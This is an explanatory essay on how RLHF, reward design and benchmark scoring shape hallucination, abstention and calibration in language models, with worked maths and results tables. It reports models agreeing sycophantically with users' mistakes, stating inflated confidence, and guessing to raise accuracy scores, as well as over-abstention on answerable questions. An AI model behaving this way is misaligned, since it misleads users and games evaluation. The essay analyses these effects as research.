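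Typicality bias would sharpen the model's distribution. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of the reference probability, and nothing else in the reward differs between answers, the optimal model raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6. A model that gave the brain myth a probability of 60% and the truth 40% would now give the myth 92%, even though raters had no preference between true and false answers. If the truth had started at 60%, it would have risen to 92% instead. In the birthday example, sharpening favours "I don't know" and treats all dates equally. Typicality bias therefore threatens accuracy mainly where a falsehood is already the most probable answer.

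Post-trained models often lack variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even choice between options, more than 94% of responses gave the same one. On some prompts the gap between the top logits was over 14 nats, which would leave odds of about 1,100 to 1 even at a temperature of 2. The paper attributes the problem to post-training for instruction following, which can include supervised fine-tuning, so typicality bias is only one possible cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* reports that variety isn't always lost, since some models are more varied than their target on some datasets.

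On factual questions, a loss of variety could lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer instead of giving several different ones. These results only suggest that possibility, because choosing between equally good options is a different task from recalling a fact.

Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Longer answers tend to contain more true claims and more false ones. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 500-word biographies were 4 percentage points less accurate than 100-word ones. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, the longer biographies contained about five times as many true claims and nearly nine times as many false ones.

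### How reward models add their own errors

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models prefer answers that state high confidence, a preference that raters had probably never expressed. They took answers from a standard test set for reward models and made two copies of each, one ending with a confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence copies, even for answers that the test set marked as the worse of a pair.

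The data used to train reward models generally doesn't include explicit confidence scores. The models may have learned to prefer confident wording from other comparisons, then extended that preference to high confidence scores. If so, they generalised a preference for style more readily than one for accuracy.

Leng and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF. The supervised fine-tuned models stated a range of confidence levels, while the RLHF models mostly chose the highest ones. Across six datasets, RLHF generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration, and stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Users would therefore see fewer wrong answers but have less warning about those that remained.

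One of their remedies retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer in each pair and low confidence on the worse one. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, this reduced calibration error on school-level mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward:

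adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 above the recent average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. If the answer scores 1 below the average, these adjustments reverse.

Both remedies treat a preferred or highly rewarded answer as correct, so they work only as well as the reward matches factual accuracy. If raters prefer a myth, a model trained this way would get a higher reward for stating it more confidently.

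Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model scores true replies above persuasive false ones. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and scored the replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a short correction 95% of the time. But the correction gave no explanation, and the researchers had picked the agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts because it scored highly with a similar reward model. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, although the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

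Human raters had the same difficulty as the reward model. They usually chose the correction with an explanation, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder. They couldn't look anything up, so their choices depended partly on what they already knew. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would probably not have fixed the reward model.

The effect on a trained model is less clear. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to choose the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to agree with the user. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Choosing among up to 32 replies from a model without that instruction reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. But two kinds, tailoring feedback to the user's tastes and repeating the user's mistakes,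 increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2.

Developers also use language models as judges, which avoids some human biases but can introduce others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with scoring instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had looked for values likely to raise this rate, and randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

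Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, offer a theoretical model of how sycophancy could sustain itself. In the model, an AI system acts on its beliefs about what feedback each kind of reply will get. It then chooses the beliefs θ that best fit the feedback it has received:

Θ\*(π) = argmin_θ Σₐ π(a) × KL(Q(·|a)‖Q_θ(·|a))

Here π(a) is how often the system gives reply a, Q is the real distribution of feedback, and Q_θ is the distribution the system predicts. If the system almost always agrees with the user, replies that correct the user get almost no weight in the sum. Its prediction of how people would respond to a correction can then be badly wrong, and the feedback it receives will not fix the error. Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to hallucination.

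This theory describes a simplified system that can't fully separate approval from accuracy, and it isn't evidence about what raters prefer. But it resembles a real difficulty in RLHF, where training can hardly reinforce an honest answer that the model almost never gives.

### When preference training reduces falsehoods

There is also good evidence that RLHF can make models more truthful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, one of the first widely used models trained with RLHF. OpenAI's announcement compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 and with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning.

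| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added information that wasn't in the prompt, on tasks that didn't allow it (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The first row covers tasks such as summarising, in which the answer should use only the text provided. Compared with GPT-3, the full training more than halved the rate of unsupported additions. (The paper itself gives 21% against 41%.) But supervised fine-tuning alone had cut the rate to 7.8%, and adding RLHF more than doubled it, possibly because raters liked the extra detail. An unsupported addition can be true, so this row doesn't directly measure falsehoods.

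Results on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, showed the opposite pattern. Supervised fine-tuning made almost no difference, and RLHF nearly doubled the score. Comparing the RLHF model only with GPT-3 would have shown an improvement on both measures and hidden that RLHF itself improved one and worsened the other.

OpenAI reported a similar gain on TruthfulQA for GPT-4 in 2023. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved a lot after RLHF. The same post-training made its multiple-choice probabilities less calibrated, so a model can repeat fewer myths even as its probabilities become a less reliable guide to whether its answers are correct. To reduce false answers, OpenAI had also trained its reward models partly on comparisons for answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false.

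In a second 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian and colleagues replaced general preferences with checks on facts. They sampled several answers to each prompt, split them into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They then used DPO to train the model to give higher probability to the answers with more accurate claims. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer on medical questions than the chat version of Llama 2.

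Another version of the method needed no reference text and used the model's own confidence in each claim to determine which answer it should be trained to prefer. This makes use of whatever the model's confidence indicates about which claims are true. It is less likely to correct a popular myth, because the model may assign high confidence to the myth too.

In *FLAME* (2024), Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues found that ordinary rewards encourage false claims by favouring longer and more detailed answers. Their method adds a separate preference for accuracy on prompts that ask for facts. It also fine-tunes the model on its own answers to those prompts, so that the examples don't contain facts it hasn't learned. The resulting model made fewer false claims and remained about as good at following instructions.

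These methods keep the same kind of training objective but change which answers count as better, so optimising for preferences doesn't inevitably increase falsehoods. But a model can raise its share of accurate claims by leaving out obscure facts, and some users would rather have the extra detail.

More recent results are mixed. Hu and colleagues' survey of reasoning models cites one 2025 study in which supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations, and another in which reinforcement learning often increased them even after supervised fine-tuning. These studies mainly concern rewards computed from known correct answers, so they don't establish how training on human preferences affects hallucination.

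### Which falsehoods RLHF reduces

The difference between the two InstructGPT measures suggests examining particular kinds of falsehood instead of looking for one overall effect. The table gives the most likely effect of RLHF when developers rely on general preferences and don't check facts separately.

| Kind of falsehood | Most likely effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Popular myths | fewer | good: large gains on TruthfulQA for InstructGPT and GPT-4 |
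| Invented details about obscure subjects | as many or more | indirect: raters miss confident errors, dislike refusals and like longer answers |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | mixed | conflicting: depends on the dataset and the kind of sycophancy |
| Additions that the prompt doesn't support | fewer than the base model, but possibly more than SFT alone | weak: one old model |

Myths are the easiest errors for raters to catch, because many people have heard the correction and anyone can look it up. The correct answer is also usually in the training text, so RLHF only has to make it more probable. RLHF is therefore best at reducing concentrated errors like these, as long as raters don't believe the myths themselves.

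Errors about obscure details are harder to correct. Raters are unlikely to know someone's birthday, and no preference between answers can give the model a date it never learned. RLHF can reduce these scattered errors only by making the model abstain or say less, but raters seem to dislike refusals and like detail, which discourages both. An experiment could test this directly by asking the base, SFT and RLHF versions of a current model about obscure people and measuring how often each gives false answers and how often it abstains.

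RLHF has probably made chat models more truthful than their base models on the questions people most often get wrong, but also made their remaining errors harder to spot. The second effect is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a model for facts they can't check, because raters also gave the least useful guidance on those facts.

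## What changes when the reward checks answers and allows abstention

If training objectives make false answers probable, changing the objective should change how often models give them. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers, where a program or another model can check each response and the reward doesn't depend on raters' preferences. Developers already train reasoning models with such rewards.

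### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 on average, or about 0.003. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing beats abstaining whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers.

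But the size of the incentive depends heavily on how often the model's answers are right. Suppose a model declines a question 10% of the time, and training can change how often it answers but not which answers it gives. With the KL penalty used in RLHF, the best policy multiplies the odds of answering by exp(p/β), where p is the probability that an answer is right and β is the weight of the penalty. If the model is right half the time when it answers and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 148, and abstention falls from 10% to 0.07%. For the unknown birthday, the odds rise by only 3%, and abstention falls to 9.8%.

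This reward therefore gives a model little direct reason to make up birthdays. But training on questions the model sometimes gets right could give it a general habit of answering, and it could then stop abstaining on birthdays too. Some researchers also train reasoning models without a KL penalty, and then the best policy never abstains, however small p is.

The same reward works well against popular myths, as long as the training questions cover them. For the model that gives the brain myth a probability of 60% and the truth 40%, a reward of 1 for the truth and 0 for the myth multiplies the odds of the truth over the myth by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The myth's probability then falls below 0.01%.

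### Penalising wrong answers

Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. Answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > L/(1 + L) = t

With a penalty of 1, the threshold t is 0.5, so the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. The table shows how often the model in the last example would decline after training, again assuming that it declined 10% of the time before training and that β is 0.1.

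| Penalty L | Threshold t | Unknown birthday | 50% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.8% | 0.07% | 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.96% | 10% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.75 | over 99.99% | 99.96% | 1.5% | 0.004% |
| 9 | 0.9 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.96% | 0.07% |

Even the smallest of these penalties nearly eliminates invented birthdays. Developers can get the same threshold without a penalty by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L.

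The table assumes that the model can distinguish the four kinds of question. If it couldn't, it would have to treat them all alike. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being right on half the questions, and the other half are about unknown birthdays. Its average chance of being right would be about 48%, so with a penalty of 1 its best strategy would be to decline every question.

### The same training with two rewards

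*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) compares two rewards by training the same models on the same factual questions with each. Both rewards give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also gives −1 for abstaining, while the ternary reward gives 0, so under the ternary reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 0.5.

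Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers and two abstentions. Under the binary reward, all four score −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the ternary reward, the average is −0.5, which gives the abstentions an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers −1.

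The table shows average results on four sets of questions, without access to documents. The models trained on only one of the four.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | none added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| | binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| | ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
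| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | none added | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | fine-tuning on right answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| | binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The binary reward made both models more accurate, but it also nearly eliminated abstention and increased false answers. Changing the reward for abstention from −1 to 0 cut the Llama model's false answers by two thirds but also lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points. Since the two versions differed only in the reward, this is strong evidence that the objective affects how often a model gives false answers, at least for small models and short factual questions.

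A binary reward doesn't always increase errors. When the Llama model could read retrieved documents, the binary reward reduced its false answers from 54.1% to 47.7%, probably because the documents made more questions answerable. The ternary reward reduced false answers much further, to 18.8%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > a, so each of the three values they tried sets a different threshold for answering. These results are for the Llama model with documents, on the question set it was trained for.

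| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

The model became more cautious as the threshold rose, as the theory predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that an abstention reward of 0 is best, but their main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is a penalty of 1 point per error. If the score deducted 3 points per error, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would come first, with 3.1 compared with −1.6 and −23.0 for the others. The best reward therefore depends on the penalty for errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the abstention reward controls this trade-off,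 and that larger models lost less accuracy.

### Lost refusals in mathematics

Training on mathematics can also make a model less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. After training, all four models declined fewer of a set of unanswerable word problems, and the rate for one Qwen model fell from 30% to 8%.

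The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. One original problem described consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the altered version left out the starting point. A model with the standard training answered 37, based on an assumption that there were 18 numbers. The model trained on unanswerable problems responded that information was missing and declined to answer.

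Each cell in the table gives the result of standard training first, then the result with 10% unanswerable problems.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable word problems | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school maths | Accuracy, competition maths (AMC 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), base | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), instruction-tuned | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
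| Qwen 2.5 Math (1.5B) | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

Shi and colleagues take the factual results as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. That may be too generous, because they tested only unanswerable factual questions. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%.

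Some of the lost accuracy may come from the training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged only about 87% of them to be properly unanswerable, so the rest may have taught the models to decline problems they could solve. The reward also gave nothing for declining an answerable problem, so it encouraged models to spot defective questions but still to guess when a sound question was too hard.

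### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of rewarding abstention, developers can ask for an answer together with a confidence and reward both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%.

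If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p. That maximum is p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Replacing the squared term with log loss would not work here, even though log loss also rewards honest confidence. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. The model would therefore earn more by giving the false answer.

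The researchers removed some paragraphs from the training material, then trained the models on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They also tested the models on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
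| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness seems to have stated about 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error matched its 37% error rate, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The combined reward corrected most of this on familiar questions, but a calibration error of 0.21 on other questions is still large.

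The combined reward didn't reduce the number of false answers, because the model still had to answer every question. Such a model should respond to a question about an unknown birthday with a date and a confidence near zero. A system could then withhold answers with confidence below a chosen threshold, and change the threshold without retraining the model.

### Following a stated threshold

Rewards that allow abstention can also fail during training. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" under the ternary reward. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always gets a positive advantage. The model may stop answering before it has found correct answers it could have learned. If every response in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero, so the group gives the model no signal to start answering again.

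*TIAR* (2026) proposes making the reward for abstaining depend on the question. Abstaining earns 1 if all the model's attempts at the question fail and −1 if they all succeed.

A single reward also sets a single confidence threshold for answering, but a doctor and a quiz player need different ones. One solution is to state the threshold in the prompt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training in which each prompt stated a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. False answers became rarer, but the model didn't adapt its behaviour to t, and its accuracy fell.

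The choice of penalty may partly explain this. In one prompt in ten, t is above 0.9 and an error loses more than 9 points, and in one in a hundred it loses more than 99. The average penalty over all values of t is infinite, so a model that ignored t would do best to abstain unless it was certain. Giving t points for abstaining would avoid the problem because every reward would lie between 0 and 1. A model that ignored t would then do best to answer whenever its chance of being correct was above 0.5, the average value of t.

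Other attempts have had similar trouble. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that a single model responded only weakly to a penalty stated in the prompt, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better. The paper also reports that Zong and colleagues (2026) found that models respond far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. A test-taker who maximised the expected score would treat equivalent rewards and penalties alike, so these models were not simply maximising their expected score.

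*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that a method designed to follow stated confidence targets gets better results, with competitive calibration and little loss of general ability. The method may solve the problem, but other groups have not yet confirmed the results.

### How benchmarks score abstention

Benchmark scores can influence a model even if developers never use them as a reward. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the highest accuracy. The developer has then selected a version that tends to guess, even though the benchmark did not change its weights. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens throughout development, because developers also use scores to choose data, architectures and training methods. In a summary for OpenAI's website, they acknowledge that evaluations "do not directly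 cause hallucinations".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a "fair" response containing hallucinations could get a 5 or 6.

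This was a small survey from mid-2025, and one of the leaderboards has since stopped updating. Some less prominent benchmarks do give credit for declining to answer. One has a question about a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing, where the correct answer to who probably planted the bomb is that we can't tell.

A model can score higher on accuracy by guessing more. The table gives an example from the results of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

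| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. If each false answer loses one point, o4-mini scores far worse, but even GPT-5-thinking-mini scores below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

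Kalai and colleagues later compared o4-mini with GPT-5-mini and found the same pattern, with accuracies of 20.6% and 16.0%. When they told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's false answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of its additional answers were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

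### Telling the model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. To test the effect, they ran four frontier models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers each question twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

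Each cell in the table gives the average score without this check first, then the score with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
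| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the prompt didn't state the rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every score. If the stated rule had no penalty, the check had the model choose the better of its two answers and never abstain, so the small gains in that column come from better guessing.

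Stating the rule had its clearest effect on the scores without the check. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with no further training. The models generally declined more often as the stated threshold rose, which is more encouraging than the results for smaller models. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

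### Three ways to calculate a hallucination rate

We can use the scores in the table to estimate how often each model gave false answers. With no penalty, the score is the share of right answers. A penalty of 1 subtracts the share of wrong answers from that, so the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers. These estimates are for the plain question, without a stated rule or a check, and could be off by about a point because the published scores are rounded.

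| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% |

Any of the three percentages of wrong answers could reasonably be called a hallucination rate, but they rank the models differently. Gemini gave the fewest false answers overall because it answered the most questions correctly. But when it didn't give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of declining, so it has the highest rate in the last column. Claude has the lowest rate there because it declined to answer about half of the questions it didn't get right. A published hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these percentages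 it is.

Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend this as a controlled comparison. Developers have since released newer models, so the figures show how frontier models behaved in early 2026. Even then, the consistency check could reduce false answers from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 9% for Gemini.

### Do benchmarks really drive training?

It is harder to show that benchmark scoring causes hallucinations than to show that the training reward does. Kalai and colleagues' experiment shows which method a developer would prefer under each scoring rule, but not what developers actually choose. IBM engineer Chris Hay agrees that benchmarks push developers to maximise accuracy, in a podcast quoted by the news site IBM Think, but this is his opinion about the industry.

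OpenAI's comparison also suggests that this pressure has limits and that developers can accept a lower accuracy score in return for fewer errors. GPT-5-thinking-mini was two points less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and OpenAI released it anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions without being told to.

The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* traces guessing to pretraining instead. It argues that pretraining rewards correct guesses without punishing wrong ones, and that companies then reduce the guessing in later training. The first claim isn't quite right, because log loss heavily punishes confident wrong guesses. But the essay is right that models guess before anyone scores them on a benchmark. The singleton bound gives a reason for such errors that doesn't depend on benchmarks.

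Benchmark scoring therefore explains why hallucinations persist better than it explains where they come from. A stronger test would compare developers, or teams within one company, that use different scoring rules to choose between the same candidate models.

### Too much abstention, and answers no one can check

Training a model to abstain can make it decline too many questions, but this risk depends on the method. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, warned that a model that declines every question isn't very useful. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. The resulting model declined 91.3% of school-level mathematics problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right for the original model. The version trained with the ternary reward declined only 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

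The right amount of caution also depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Users rarely state a threshold, so even a model that follows stated rules well may have to estimate the harm itself.

These rewards are also hard to use because someone must know the right answer. If the answer key repeats a popular myth, training will reinforce it. Automated judges make mistakes too, and Kalai and colleagues note that they sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. A biography is harder to score than a date because it may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false.

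Developers can train a model to abstain without knowing everyone's birthday, if they have enough questions with known answers for it to learn when it is likely to be wrong and the habit carries over to other questions. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, it carried over at least to similar tests. On MuSiQue, a set of difficult questions that the models hadn't trained on, the Llama model gave false answers 83.6% of the time with the binary reward and 16.0% with the ternary one. Answers about obscure birthdays are harder to check, but the model's task is easier because it only has to recognise that it has no information.

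### Changing the pretraining loss

All of these methods change later stages of training and leave maximum likelihood pretraining as it is. Developers could also change the pretraining loss, for example by penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong next token. Vempala told IBM Think that this "might have other undesirable consequences". Researchers don't fully understand why next-token prediction with the log loss works so well for generating whole documents, so they can't predict whether a different loss would make the model worse overall.

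Such a reward is also hard to apply in pretraining, because most pretraining text doesn't consist of questions with answers that a program can check. A token that differs from the next one in the document may still continue the sentence truthfully, like "Germany" in the Einstein example. A loss that favoured "I don't know" over every mismatch could teach a model to abstain even when its own continuation was true.
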